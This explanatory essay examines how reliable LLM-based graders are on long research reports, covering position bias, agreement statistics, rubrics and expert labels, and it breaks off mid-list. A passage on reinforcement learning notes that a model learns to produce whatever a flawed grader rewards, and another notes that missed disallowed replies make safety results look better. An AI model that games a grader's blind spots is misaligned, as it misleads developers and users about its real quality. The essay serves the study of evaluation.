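# How reliable automated graders are on long AI answers: length bias and unsupported claims

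## How an automated grader assesses a long answer

An automated grader is a program that scores a language model's answer without a person. Today the program is nearly always a large language model itself. The answer may be a one-line reply or a deep research report, which is a long, cited document that a system such as ChatGPT Deep Research or Gemini Deep Research writes after finding its own sources on the web. Most automated graders are judges, language models prompted to score an answer or choose between answers. Others are claim checkers, which split an answer into separate claims and test each one against evidence.

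People use models to grade long answers because the texts are long and experts are expensive. Chen, Dong and colleagues assembled 1,966 such answers, including research reports, scientific surveys and stories, into a collection called LongJudgeBench (*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, 2026). The answers average 9,249.7 tokens, the pieces of words in which language models read text. In English, a token averages about three-quarters of a word. The median research report is about 9,600 tokens long, or some 7,000 words if it is in English.

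Reading 7,000 words takes an expert perhaps half an hour, but checking them takes far longer. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) first tried to verify research reports claim by claim against the scientific literature. They found that one report can hold hundreds of verifiable statements and that one hard claim can take hours to check. Specialists also slowed down and made more errors when a report strayed even slightly from their own topic. The team gave up on checking every claim and had experts check a sample of about 40 per report. Even so, the finished set of 944 claims from 20 reports took more than 400 hours of expert work, or at least 25 minutes a claim over four rounds.

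The number of claims in a report depends on what counts as a claim. In *DeepResearchEval*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted statements about numbers, dates, events, places and people, and found averages of 25 to 87 per report across nine commercial systems. They graded 900 reports, containing about 50,000 such statements in total. At 25 minutes per statement, experts would need around 20,000 hours to check them all. Many of these statements are surely easier to check than the ones Huang and colleagues sampled for their importance and risk, but even a tenth of that time would be a year's work for one person.

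An expert's overall impression costs much less. Chen and colleagues paid about $2,260 (about $3.50 a document) to have two annotators score each of 640 documents on structure, presentation and bias, without asking them to verify every fact. Similarly, some automated graders return an overall impression of the answer, while others return the results of a check.

### Four grading designs

Take an invented case. A user gives an AI system a water utility's report and asks for a summary of what it means for local residents. According to the report, the utility tested 500 homes, 20 of them exceeded the legal limit for lead, all 20 date from before 1950, and the utility replaced 300 pipes. The system's answer makes five claims:

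- (a) The utility tested 500 homes.
- (b) Of these homes, 4% exceeded the limit.
- (c) Every home built before 1950 exceeds the limit.
- (d) The utility replaced 3,000 pipes.
- (e) Lead harms children's development.

Claims (a) and (b) follow from the utility's report, (b) by dividing 20 by 500. Claim (c) is false, and nothing in the report supports it. The report found that all the homes over the limit were old, not that all old homes are over the limit. Claim (d) contradicts the report. Claim (e) is true, but the report does not mention it.

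In pairwise grading, the judge receives the user's question and two answers, usually with instructions about what to value, and picks the better answer or declares a tie. It might compare the water answer with a shorter one that contains only (a) and (b), and return a single letter, which doesn't show whether the mention of the 3,000 pipes affected the choice.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CompareDR*, use an elaborate version of this design on research reports. A model first maps each report's claims, their conditions and the passages that support them. For each written guideline (about eight per task), the program then finds the relevant passages in both reports and lists the differences. The judge, GPT-5.5, picks one of five levels, from clearly worse to clearly better. To turn such choices into scores, Wu and colleagues extend a statistical model known as Bradley–Terry. In its basic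 form, each answer $i$ has a strength $s_i$, and the probability that answer $i$ beats answer $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}.$$

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that best account for the observed wins. The extension also uses ties and the degree of each preference. The drawback is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of systems. Nine systems make 36 pairs per task, or 1,440 pairs over the 40 tasks in CompareDR.

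When a judge compares two answers in one prompt, it can favour one because of where it appears, a tendency called position bias. Chen and colleagues measured this by swapping the two answers and counting the pairs in which the judge picked the same position both times, contradicting its own verdict. On pairs of creative writing, the rate ranged from 10.6% for Kimi-K2.6 to 78.7% for the small, older GPT-4o-mini. On pairs of medical reviews, it ranged from 21.1% for Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off to 55.6% for GPT-5.2, so a newer, stronger model isn't necessarily less biased.

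Wu and colleagues found that swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict much less often. The winner changed in 6.49% of 6,783 swapped comparisons, and another 2.40% moved between a tie and a win. They had chosen GPT-5.5 as the judge partly because it was more consistent. In a trial on 20 tasks, it reversed its verdict 6.31% of the time, compared with 15.29% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also had an easier task, since it usually compared selected passages under one narrow guideline, while the judges in the test by Chen and colleagues compared whole answers without either aid. Its verdicts on readability, which it based on the full reports, were less stable than those on the other qualities.

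The usual remedy for position bias is to grade every pair in both orders and average the results. A judge that always picks the first answer then gives each answer one win. This cancels the bias, but the resulting tie gives no information about the answers, and the method doubles the amount of grading.

Pointwise grading avoids the problem of answer order because the judge grades one answer at a time. In the simplest version, the judge receives the question and the answer and returns a single score, such as 7 out of 10, often with a short written reason. As with the letter in pairwise grading, a 7 for the water answer could mean that the judge missed the error in claim (d), or that it detected the error but deducted little for it.

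Judges of either kind may also receive a reference, which is a model answer or expert text for comparison. This differs from a source, which is the document that the answer cites or was meant to be based on. In the water case, the utility's report is the source, and an engineer's summary of it could serve as a reference. A judge given only the summary can catch the error of 3,000 pipes if the engineer happened to include the report's figure of 300. Extra material also lengthens the prompt. When Chen and colleagues combined long answers with references and rubrics, some prompts exceeded the judge's input limit, and the judge returned no valid grade.

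A rubric replaces the one broad question with a list of narrow ones. The judge receives the user's question, the answer and the list, and returns a separate verdict on each item. Wu and colleagues use rubrics alongside pairwise comparisons. Their rubrics have about 19 items per task and describe what earns each score from 1 to 5. The judge reads the full report with a batch of items and gives a score and a reason for each item. A program converts the scores to a scale from 0 to 100 and averages them within each category.

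Wang and colleagues have a model write the criteria as well. For every task it takes four general dimensions (coverage, insight, instruction following and clarity), adds one to three that suit the task, and assigns weights. The overall score is

$$S = \sum_d W_d \sum_c w_{d,c}\, s_{d,c},$$

where $s_{d,c}$ is the judge's score from 1 to 10 on criterion $c$ of dimension $d$, $w_{d,c}$ is the weight of that criterion within its dimension, and $W_d$ is the weight of the dimension. Both sets of weights add up to one. If coverage had a weight of 0.6 and clarity 0.4, with one criterion each, scores of 8 and 9 would give 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 9 = 8.4.

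The level of such a score means little by itself. When Wang and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Pro with GPT-5 as the judge, the best system's average fell from 8.51 to 5.29, but seven of the nine systems kept their rank and the other two, which were adjacent, swapped places. A rubric score also doesn't reflect anything the rubric's items leave out. If the items for the water summary cover only the number of homes tested, the share over the limit and the effects on health, the answer can earn full marks despite its unsupported claim about 3,000 pipes.

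Claim-by-claim checking starts from what the answer asserts. The checker receives the answer and some body of evidence, splits the answer into claims, sets aside those that no evidence could settle, and looks for evidence on the rest. It returns a label for each claim and usually a summary figure, such as the share of claims that passed. The evidence differs from one checker to another:

- Fan, Niu and colleagues, in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), give the judge one claim and one source that the report cites for it. The judge returns 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none.
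- Wang and colleagues let the checker search the web, for up to 30 steps, and label each statement Right, Wrong or Unknown. Their summary figure is the share of statements labelled Right.
- Huang and colleagues check each sentence against the wider scientific literature and label it supported, inconclusive or contradictory. One contradicted part makes the whole sentence contradictory.

The grade depends on what evidence the checker uses. A sound checker with only the utility's report would pass (a) and (b) and give the water answer two out of five. With a search engine, it would probably also pass (e) and give three. Checkers that follow citations typically skip any sentence without a citation marker, even when its support appears elsewhere in the report being graded (Han, Kim and colleagues, *DEER*, 2025). Other checkers use only part of the source. SurGE, a benchmark for machine-written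 scientific surveys, judges citations from the titles and abstracts of the cited papers (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, 2026), so it could miss an error about something in the body of a paper.

Wang and colleagues applied both their quality score and their claim check to the nine systems, and the two rankings differed considerably. Manus placed eighth on quality and first on facts, with 82.30% of its statements labelled Right. DeepSeek was last on quality and third on facts, while Claude-Sonnet-4.5 was second on quality and eighth on facts. The claim checker matched human experts on 73% of 80 statements, so the gaps of a few tenths of a point between second, third and fourth place on facts mean very little. A drop from second place to eighth is harder to explain as noise, and a buyer could easily pick a different product depending on which ranking they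 saw.

### Where the grades go

Public rankings are the most visible use of automated graders. Wu and colleagues ranked ChatGPT Deep Research first of nine systems, with 83.08 points out of 100, and LongCat-DeepResearch second, with 82.62. Several of these researchers work at Meituan, which makes LongCat, so an independent check of this narrow gap would be useful.

Developers can use the same scores to select models, such as when deciding whether a new version beats the existing ones. Full comparison uses many tokens, and the recorded grading for CompareDR used at least 688 million. Wu and colleagues found that comparing a new system with two existing systems instead of six would cut the extra token use by 64%, but would introduce an average error of 0.318 points in the new system's score. That error is large relative to the 0.46 points that separate the top two systems.

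Developers also use grades to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards the kind of answer that earned more. DR Tulu (2025) used rubrics to supply the reward for a deep research model, and the Open Rubric System (2026) supplies rewards by using rubrics to compare pairs of answers. A grader's mistakes in training affect the model's answers as well as its ranking, because the model learns to produce whatever the grader rewards.

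Finally, developers rely on automated graders in the safety results they publish. In 2025 OpenAI released an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, the document that reports its tests of the model. The addendum compares the August 15 version of ChatGPT's default model with the version launched on October 3. OpenAI used "LLM-based grading models" to score the replies for content that its policies disallow. The main measure, "not_unsafe", records whether a reply was free of disallowed content, so any disallowed reply that the grader missed would make the model look safer than it was.

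### How short the earlier test answers were

In meta-evaluation, researchers test a grader by comparing its verdicts with labels they trust, usually from people. They have done a lot of this testing, but mostly on short text. Chen and colleagues measured the length of the answers in seven earlier benchmarks for graders.

| Benchmark | What it tests in a judge | Mean length (tokens) | Median length (tokens) |
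|---|---|---|---|
| RPR | Preferences that shift with context | 94.0 | 89 |
| LLMBar | Resistance to answers that only seem to follow instructions | 106.0 | 49 |
| PreferenceBench | Pairwise choice with references and rubrics | 177.2 | 168 |
| MT-Bench | Agreement with people on multi-turn questions | 194.0 | 142 |
| RewardBench | Picking the preferred answer over the rejected one | 194.8 | 115 |
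| RewardBench 2 | Picking the preferred answer over rejected ones | 312.3 | 265 |
| JudgeBench | Correctness in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code | 446.0 | 387 |

Even the longest of these averages, 446 tokens, is only a few paragraphs, about a twentieth of the LongJudgeBench average. A good result on such a benchmark is evidence that a judge can assess a few paragraphs, but not that it would notice if the ninth section of a report contradicted the second, or if one of six subtopics received a single sentence.

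There is little other evidence. Long-form RewardBench, also from 2026, has answers of around 3,000 tokens, but Chen and colleagues object that a model judge produced most of its labels, so a high score may only mean that one judge agrees with another. LongJudgeBench uses labels from human annotators, and its texts range from reasoning texts averaging about 3,050 tokens to scientific surveys averaging 28,758. Across its tasks, the most accurate combination of judge and extra material matched the human verdicts 67% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing between two answers.

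## Agreement, consistency and validity

People who call an automated grader reliable may mean agreement, consistency or validity. Agreement means that the grader's verdicts match those of people whose judgment is trusted. Consistency means that the grader returns the same verdict when someone runs it again or changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answers. Validity means that the score measures the quality it is meant to measure.

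A grader can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose an automated grader gives the summary of the water utility's report 7 out of 10 for accuracy every time, and an engineer who skims the summary also gives it 7. The grader is consistent and agrees with the engineer. But if both rewarded the fluent prose and missed that the summary lists 3,000 pipes instead of the report's 300, the 7 is not a valid measure of accuracy.

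Researchers use these terms in different ways. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) lists accuracy and kappa under "judgment validity", although both measure agreement with a set of labels. Agreement is evidence of validity only if the labels record the quality the grader is meant to measure.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which the judge and a person give the same label. Two raters who labelled at random would also agree on some items, and on most of them if both used one label nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

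$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Multiplying the two raters' shares for each label and adding the products gives $p_e$. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

If a judge and an expert each accept or reject the same 200 answers and agree on 170, their agreement is 85%. When each accepts half of the answers, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70. When each accepts 90%, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to (0.85 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.17.

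In the second case, the judge is less reliable than 85% agreement suggests. The expert and the judge each reject 20 answers, but only 5 are the same, so the judge passes 15 of the 20 answers that the expert would reject. A judge that accepted everything would reach 90% raw agreement, with a kappa of 0. Many grading tasks are similarly unbalanced, because most claims in a decent report are correct and the grader's job is to find the few that aren't.

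Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared raw agreement with kappa in *Reliability without Validity*. They ran 21 judges from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on three benchmarks of short answers and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where people had picked the better of two answers or declared a tie, raw agreement ranged from 79% to 85% and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51. Kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points lower than raw agreement for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, with raw agreement of 84.9%.

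Norman and colleagues write that the gap arises because MT-Bench's labels are balanced between A, B and tie, which raises the agreement expected by chance. But when two raters use three labels in the same proportions, chance agreement is lowest, at one third, if all the labels are equally common. Raw agreement of 0.85 would then correspond to a kappa of 0.78, not the 0.48 they give. To get Gemini 3.1 Pro's two figures from a single set of items, chance agreement would have to be 0.69, which would mean that both raters gave one label to about 80% of the items.

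More likely, the two figures cover different sets of pairs. Raw agreement leaves out every pair that people called a tie. Norman and colleagues don't say whether kappa does too, but judging by the numbers, it probably doesn't. Suppose people call 20% of pairs a tie and the judge never does. If the judge agrees with people on 83% of the other pairs, it agrees with them on 66% of all pairs. Chance agreement is 0.40, so kappa is 0.44, near the middle of the 21 reported values. The 20% is an assumption, and other patterns of ties would also fit.

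On RewardBench, kappa should be twice the raw agreement minus one, because the benchmark has two labels, no ties, and a random order that makes the labels equally common. For GPT-4.1, this formula predicts a kappa of 0.81 from a raw agreement of 0.906, and the reported value is 0.809. The same formula matches the reported kappas of all 21 judges to within 0.05. The average gap between raw agreement and kappa is only about 10 points.

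In the invented example, correcting for chance on the untied pairs alone would lower 0.83 to 0.66. The rest of the fall, to 0.44, comes from ties that the judge failed to identify. Norman and colleagues are right that 85% agreement overstates how well these judges match people, but probably more than half of the gap on MT-Bench is due to ties rather than chance. Readers of an agreement figure should check which items it leaves out.

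### Repeating a verdict

The simplest test of consistency is to run a judge again on the same items. Norman and colleagues ran 17 judges three to five times each, with temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, set to zero. On MT-Bench, the average test–retest reliability was 0.944, where 1 is perfect repetition. Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability (0.992) but also the strongest position bias of all 21 judges. It changed its verdict on 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs when the two answers swapped places, and on 36.7% of pairs on JudgeBench's harder questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash had nearly the same test–retest reliability (0.988) and changed its verdict on 12.2% of the swapped MT-Bench pairs.

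Norman and colleagues call this a paradox, though it is easy to explain. A judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict every time. Consistency is also easy to achieve at temperature zero, because a model's output varies little at that setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on both tests. Its reliability was 0.977, and swapping the answers' order changed only 3.5% of its verdicts.

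A tougher test is to change the answer in ways that shouldn't affect its grade. In *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), Dev, Sloan and colleagues at the RAND Corporation tested four judges this way: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. In one task, the judges scored school essays from 1 to 6. They gave the expected score 60% of the time after a paraphrase, 42.5% after a rewrite that made the essay longer, and between 35% and 52.5% after changes to blank lines, spacing or indentation.

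Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in formatting affect judges' scores more than changes in wording do. But when the judges scored unchanged essays a second time, only 37.5% of the scores matched the expected ones, so it is hard to attribute mismatches on this task to layout or added length. Because the scores were compared with expected scores rather than the judges' own earlier ones, the low figure also mixes instability with ordinary disagreement.

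The judges did better on FORTRESS, a safety benchmark, where they made yes-or-no decisions about misuse of AI. Unchanged replies got the expected label 83% of the time, longer versions 65% and paraphrases 57.5%. Here the rewriting does seem to have affected the labels, and paraphrasing lowered the rate of expected labels more than formatting did. Each test used only about ten items, so one item can change a judge's result by about ten points.

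The grading scale can change a verdict too. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had six judges score the same items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed. It converted the scores to a common range and calculated the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. A judge whose scores rose in proportion to the scale would get 1. The average was 0.949 for rating toxic text but 0.740 for the open-ended answers in MT-Bench, where the small model Mistral-7B got only 0.479. The judges ran at temperature 1, so some of the disagreement between scales is probably ordinary variation between runs.

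Li and colleagues also had twelve graduate students score 150 of the items. Across all tasks, the judges' average scores agreed most closely with the students' scores on the 0–5 scale (0.853) and least closely on the 0–10 scale (0.805), but on MT-Bench agreement was highest on the 0–10 scale. With 25 items per task, these results are weak evidence for preferring any one scale.

Their comparison of people with models is more informative. Over all tasks, the panel of six model judges had a reliability of 0.944, about the same as the students. But the judges were less reliable than the students on MT-Bench (0.632 against 0.899) and on summaries (0.573 against 0.930). Part of the difference comes from the larger student panel, since averaging more raters removes more noise. By the standard formula for panel size, six students would still have reached about 0.82 on MT-Bench and 0.87 on summaries.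 The judges disagreed with each other most on the open-ended tasks, which are the closest in the study to grading a report.

The pooled figure obscures this because it mixes very different items. Raters easily agree that a clearly toxic sentence and a harmless one deserve different scores, and a wide spread of easy cases raises the coefficient.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows how far this effect can go. He built 210 short science answers, each with a ten-item checklist, so that the correct verdict on every item was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers, and its output was usable for 180 of them. Zhu then computed KR-20, a coefficient from educational testing that needs no correct labels. It measures how far the items on a test rank people, or here answers, in the same way. For $K$ items with an average correlation of $r$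 between them, its standardised form is

$$\frac{K r}{1 + (K-1)\, r}.$$

With ten items and an average correlation of 0.098, the coefficient is 0.52. The formula does not take into account whether the judge was right. Zhu got 0.5223 from the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 from the correct verdicts. In a simulation, he held the judge's error rate at 4.72% and varied only how widely the answers differed in quality. The coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

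Such a number mostly reflects the test answers rather than the reliability of the judge. Comparing the judge's decisions with correct labels was much more useful because it showed that nearly all the mistakes favoured the answer. The judge accepted 10.4% of the checklist items that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present.

### Preference and correctness

Which judge looks best depends on what the labels record. MT-Bench records which answer people preferred, while JudgeBench records which answer is correct. When Norman and colleagues ranked their judges by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 came 17th on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench. Eleven of the 21 judges moved by at least four places between benchmarks, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the top three on every benchmark.

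Ranks exaggerate some of these changes. On MT-Bench, the kappas of neighbouring judges differ by less than 0.01 on average, so a tiny difference in kappa can move a judge several places. Other changes reflect large differences in kappa. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 had similar kappas on MT-Bench (0.465 and 0.489) but very different ones on JudgeBench (0.283 and 0.875). Someone who chose Llama because it matched human preferences would have a judge that is poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

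Planted errors test validity more directly, because the experimenter knows what the judge should find. Dev and colleagues altered 16 transcripts of AI agents at work so that each broke a rule. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of the violations, and the other three judges missed 2 each. Gemini 2.5 Pro also flagged 4 of 16 transcripts that were supposed to pass.

### Agreement on long answers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short texts. Chen and colleagues put the same questions to judges of the much longer answers in LongJudgeBench, which combines six datasets:

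- DeepResearch Bench has 200 Chinese research reports. Three experts scored each one for comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well it followed instructions.
- RealDeepResearch has 640 reports in Chinese and English, with their original tables and layout. Two annotators scored each for structure, presentation and bias.
- SurGE has four scientific surveys on each of 41 computer science topics, one of them written by people. Two experts ranked the four for structure and again for content.
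- WritingPreferenceBench has 263 pairs of creative texts of similar length. At least two of three professional evaluators agreed on the better one.
- VerifyBench has 316 worked solutions to problems, and the judge decides whether the final answer is correct.
- MA has 90 pairs of medical reviews. Eight graduate students compared each pair for insight.

Chen and colleagues tested seven models as judges, one of them both with and without its reasoning mode. Each judge worked with the instructions alone, with a rubric, with a reference, and with both a rubric and a reference, though the creative writing had no suitable references. Average accuracy across the 32 combinations of judge and setup was 56.4%, and only 12 combinations exceeded 60%. The best was Qwen3-Max with a reference, at 67.4%. Newer or more expensive models were not always better. GPT-5.2 scored below most of the others, and reasoning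 mode lowered Qwen3-32B's average from 57.6% to 52.5%. The test did not include GPT-5.5, the judge in CompareDR, or any model from Anthropic or Google.

The table gives the average accuracy of the eight judges on each task, in per cent.

| Task | Instructions only | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports (DeepResearch Bench) | 54.8 | 70.8 | 62.7 | 70.3 |
| Research reports (RealDeepResearch) | 41.8 | 47.9 | 42.1 | 46.6 |
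| Scientific surveys, structure | 54.5 | 61.8 | 60.9 | 48.7 |
| Scientific surveys, content | 58.1 | 49.4 | 54.3 | 53.4 |
| Creative writing | 57.7 | 57.8 | – | – |
| Checking a final answer (VerifyBench) | 54.9 | 54.7 | 81.7 | 78.4 |
| Medical reviews, insight | 51.6 | 47.6 | 50.3 | 49.8 |

References seem to be the most useful aid overall. Excluding creative writing, they raise the average from 52.6% to 58.7%. Most of that gain comes from VerifyBench, where the reference is the correct final answer and the judge only has to compare answers with it. Without VerifyBench, the average rises from 52.2% to 54.1%. References help much less when the judge has to weigh two long documents against them.

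Rubrics helped most on DeepResearch Bench. With a rubric, the judges matched the experts' verdicts about as often as the experts agreed with each other (68.4%), though the two percentages may have been calculated differently. Rubrics made the judges worse on survey content and medical insight. On survey structure, the judges were less accurate with both a rubric and a reference than with neither. Prompt length may be part of the reason, since the four surveys on a topic total about 115,000 tokens even without a reference.

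### What counts as guessing

Chen and colleagues describe their overall average as only slightly above the 50% that a judge would get by guessing. That baseline is right for a judge that must choose between two answers and never declares a tie. But most of these judges scored the research reports one at a time, and Chen and colleagues then compared the scores of each pair. If a judge gave both reports an 8 and the human averages differed at all, they counted the judge as wrong. They also counted refusals and prompts too long for the model as errors.

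A judge's accuracy can therefore fall below the 50% expected from guessing even when most of the orderings it gives are correct. If it gives equal scores to 30% of pairs and orders 65% of the rest correctly, its accuracy is 0.7 × 65%, or about 46%. Something like this happened on RealDeepResearch, where the judges averaged 41.8% with instructions alone. The scores of all eight judges still correlated positively with people's scores (rank correlations of 0.18 to 0.35), which would be very hard to achieve if they had ordered most pairs the wrong way round.

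Ties probably also explain part of the gain from rubrics. On DeepResearch Bench, a rubric raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 38% to 69%. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that allows for ties, rose only from 0.23 to 0.28, and Spearman's rank correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.41. Two answers are less likely to tie on a total of several item scores than on a single mark out of ten, so the rubric may have broken many ties without making the grader's judgments much better.

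Some of the low scores are real failures. Given a reference, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the experts on survey content for 17% of pairs, and its rank correlation with them was −0.57, so it tended to rank the surveys in the opposite order. The baseline also doesn't fit VerifyBench, where a program that always gave the more common of the two labels would score that label's share of the examples.

The overall average of 56.4% thus understates how similar the judges' scores are to people's. But a tie or a refusal doesn't help someone who has to choose between two reports, so the low accuracy is a fair measure of how useful the judges would be to them.

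### Order and length

Chen and colleagues averaged the results over both orders of the answers to reduce position bias on the creative writing. A judge that reverses its verdict when the order is swapped is right once and wrong once, so each such pair counts as half correct in its accuracy. If a judge declared few ties, one can therefore estimate how often it was right when it gave the same verdict in both orders.

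DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict on 62% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. Its overall accuracy was 58.4%, so it must have been right on about 72% of the pairs where its verdict stayed the same. Kimi-K2.6, the most consistent judge, was right on only about 57% of such pairs. A buyer who looked only at consistency would pick Kimi, even though its verdicts matched people's less often. Running DeepSeek in both orders and keeping only the verdicts that agree would give more accurate results, but for only 38% of pairs.

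Chen and colleagues also tested whether accuracy falls as answers get longer. They took four of the stronger judges, gave them instructions only, and split each dataset into quarters by length. Accuracy generally fell from the shortest quarter to the longest on RealDeepResearch, SurGE and VerifyBench. It peaked in the second quarter on DeepResearch Bench. Accuracy did not decline with length on creative writing, and some judges did better on longer texts. The medical reviews showed no clear pattern.

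Even where accuracy fell, length may not be the cause. One of the four surveys on each SurGE topic comes from a simple system that writes about 2,200 tokens, while the others average between 23,000 and 47,000. Most of the shortest pairs include the simple system's survey, so the quarters differ in which systems they compare as well as in length. Similarly, longer solutions in VerifyBench may belong to harder problems. To isolate the effect of length, an experiment would have to change the length while keeping the quality fixed.

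### What the labels cover

Another benchmark of research reports, *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), gives much higher figures. It took some of its tasks from DeepResearch Bench and paired reports that differed in length by no more than 10%. GPT-4.1 picked the better report in 91.9% of 160 pairs, while no judge in LongJudgeBench did better than 74.7% on reports from DeepResearch Bench.

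The main difference is in the labels, which Liu and colleagues took from two other models, Gemini-2.5-Pro and o3-mini, that scored the reports with rubrics. People with or studying for PhDs then checked the results and removed cases where they completely disagreed. Liu and colleagues also kept only pairs for which separate scores mostly favored the same report. GPT-4.1's 91.9% therefore measures agreement with other models on cases that people had not removed, and it could be high partly because the models make the same mistakes. GPT-4.1 also lost its lead when the task changed slightly to finding the best of three reports, which it did 60.1% of the time, against 91.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

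More tests against human labels would help. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026) describes a competition in which teams design graders for deep research reports and the organisers compare the results with human judgments.

In one LongJudgeBench task, a user asked how to simulate an external electric field in the chemistry program Gaussian when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens. It covered the program's syntax, a rival program and much general background, but gave only a few sentences to the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26 out of 10, while people gave it 5.87.

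In a second case, the user asked how to implement Streamable HTTP, a method that Anthropic had recently released for sending data between programs. The answer, at about 14,000 tokens, mostly described a different Anthropic feature that also streams data. Qwen3-Max confused the two and gave the answer 8.85, while people gave it 5.37. Chen and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate failures, so they don't show how often such failures happen. In both cases, the judge rewarded coverage of the general topic when the user had asked about something specific. Running the judge again would probably have produced similar scores.

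Measuring a judge's agreement with people would not reveal every error of this kind either. The annotators of RealDeepResearch, for instance, did not try to verify every fact, so a judge could match their scores perfectly and still miss the error about the 3,000 pipes.

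## Experts as the standard of comparison

Recent experiments on long answers give reasons to doubt each step of the usual argument for testing automated graders against experts. The argument is that experts can tell a good answer from a bad one, and their labels record what they know, so a grader whose verdicts match the labels is a good grader.

### Whether experts catch errors

Measuring how often experts are right requires claims with known answers. Huang and colleagues hid such claims among the ones their specialists checked for DeepFact. The specialists were PhD students with first-author papers in their fields, which included control theory and public health. Each wrote six research questions, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident checking. They knew that the work contained hidden tests and that full pay depended on passing them.

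Most of the hidden claims were planted errors. Huang and colleagues took real sentences from the reports and altered them to imitate mistakes that deep research systems make:

- One report credited a finding about antibiotic resistance in soil to a 2025 paper and another finding to a 2012 paper. The altered sentence swapped the two papers.
- A report estimated that about one in 1,000 bacterial cells carries a resistance gene. The altered sentence said one in 300.
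- A report described perseverance as one of several factors linked to language learners' listening scores. The altered sentence called it the primary factor.

The team could plant errors in fields it didn't know well, because confirming that a change made a sentence wrong is much easier than checking the sentence from scratch. The team also hid some true claims, narrow statements that a model and then a person had checked against the cited source.

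Working alone, the specialists labelled only 60.8% of the known-answer claims correctly. The test set has 143 such claims, 120 planted errors and 23 true claims, so someone who called every claim unsupported would have scored 84%. At most 23 of the specialists' 56 wrong labels could have been on true claims, so they missed at least 33 of the planted errors, or more than a quarter.

About a month after the main work, the team showed the specialists these claims and explained how it had made them. The specialists then agreed with the intended answer 99.3% of the time. They could evidently recognise the errors once someone pointed them out, but had trouble finding them in a long report. Because the team designed the errors to be subtle, the 60.8% figure isn't an estimate of how often specialists are right about ordinary claims.

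### Whether labels record what experts know

When two experts label the same answer differently, either one is mistaken or the labels reflect something other than knowledge. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark, physicians mark whether a model's reply meets a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these marks and found that physicians split on 22.5% of cases. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so two physicians marking at random at that rate would split on about 35% of cases. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore only about 0.36.

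Some of the disagreement among physicians comes from unclear test questions. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the user's question was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Where medicine had no settled answer, they split on 13.4%, almost the same as for clear cases. Better-written questions should therefore reduce disagreement, although this factor explains only about 3% of the variation in it.

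Borgohain and Mariathas also calculated that differences in leniency between physicians account for 2.4% of the variation in the marks, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8%, which they treat as noise in how physicians judge particular cases, also includes real differences in quality between replies, because their model has no term for the reply. For example, both physicians may agree that one reply meets a criterion and another doesn't. Judging by how often physicians disagree, these differences in quality make up roughly a quarter of the remainder, which would leave disagreement accounting for about 60% of all the variation.

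Experts disagree more about research reports. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI studied this with ScholarQA-CS2, the institute's own benchmark of computer science questions from real users. The benchmark's judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash, gives each report four scores and averages them. One score is for coverage. The other three are the share of paragraphs that address the question, the share of claims that the cited sources fully support (citation recall), and the share of citations that support their claims (citation precision).

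Five annotators, four of them with PhDs, compared reports from six systems, three reports at a time. There were three settings:

- **Random questions.** Two annotators ranked the reports on each of 200 questions by overall preference, with ties allowed. This produced 600 pairs of reports.
- **Near-experts.** Four annotators each answered for five questions close to their own field. They rated the separate qualities of each report before ranking the reports, which produced 60 pairs.
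- **Deep experts.** All five annotators wrote five questions each on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. They then rated and ranked the reports in the same way, which produced 75 pairs.

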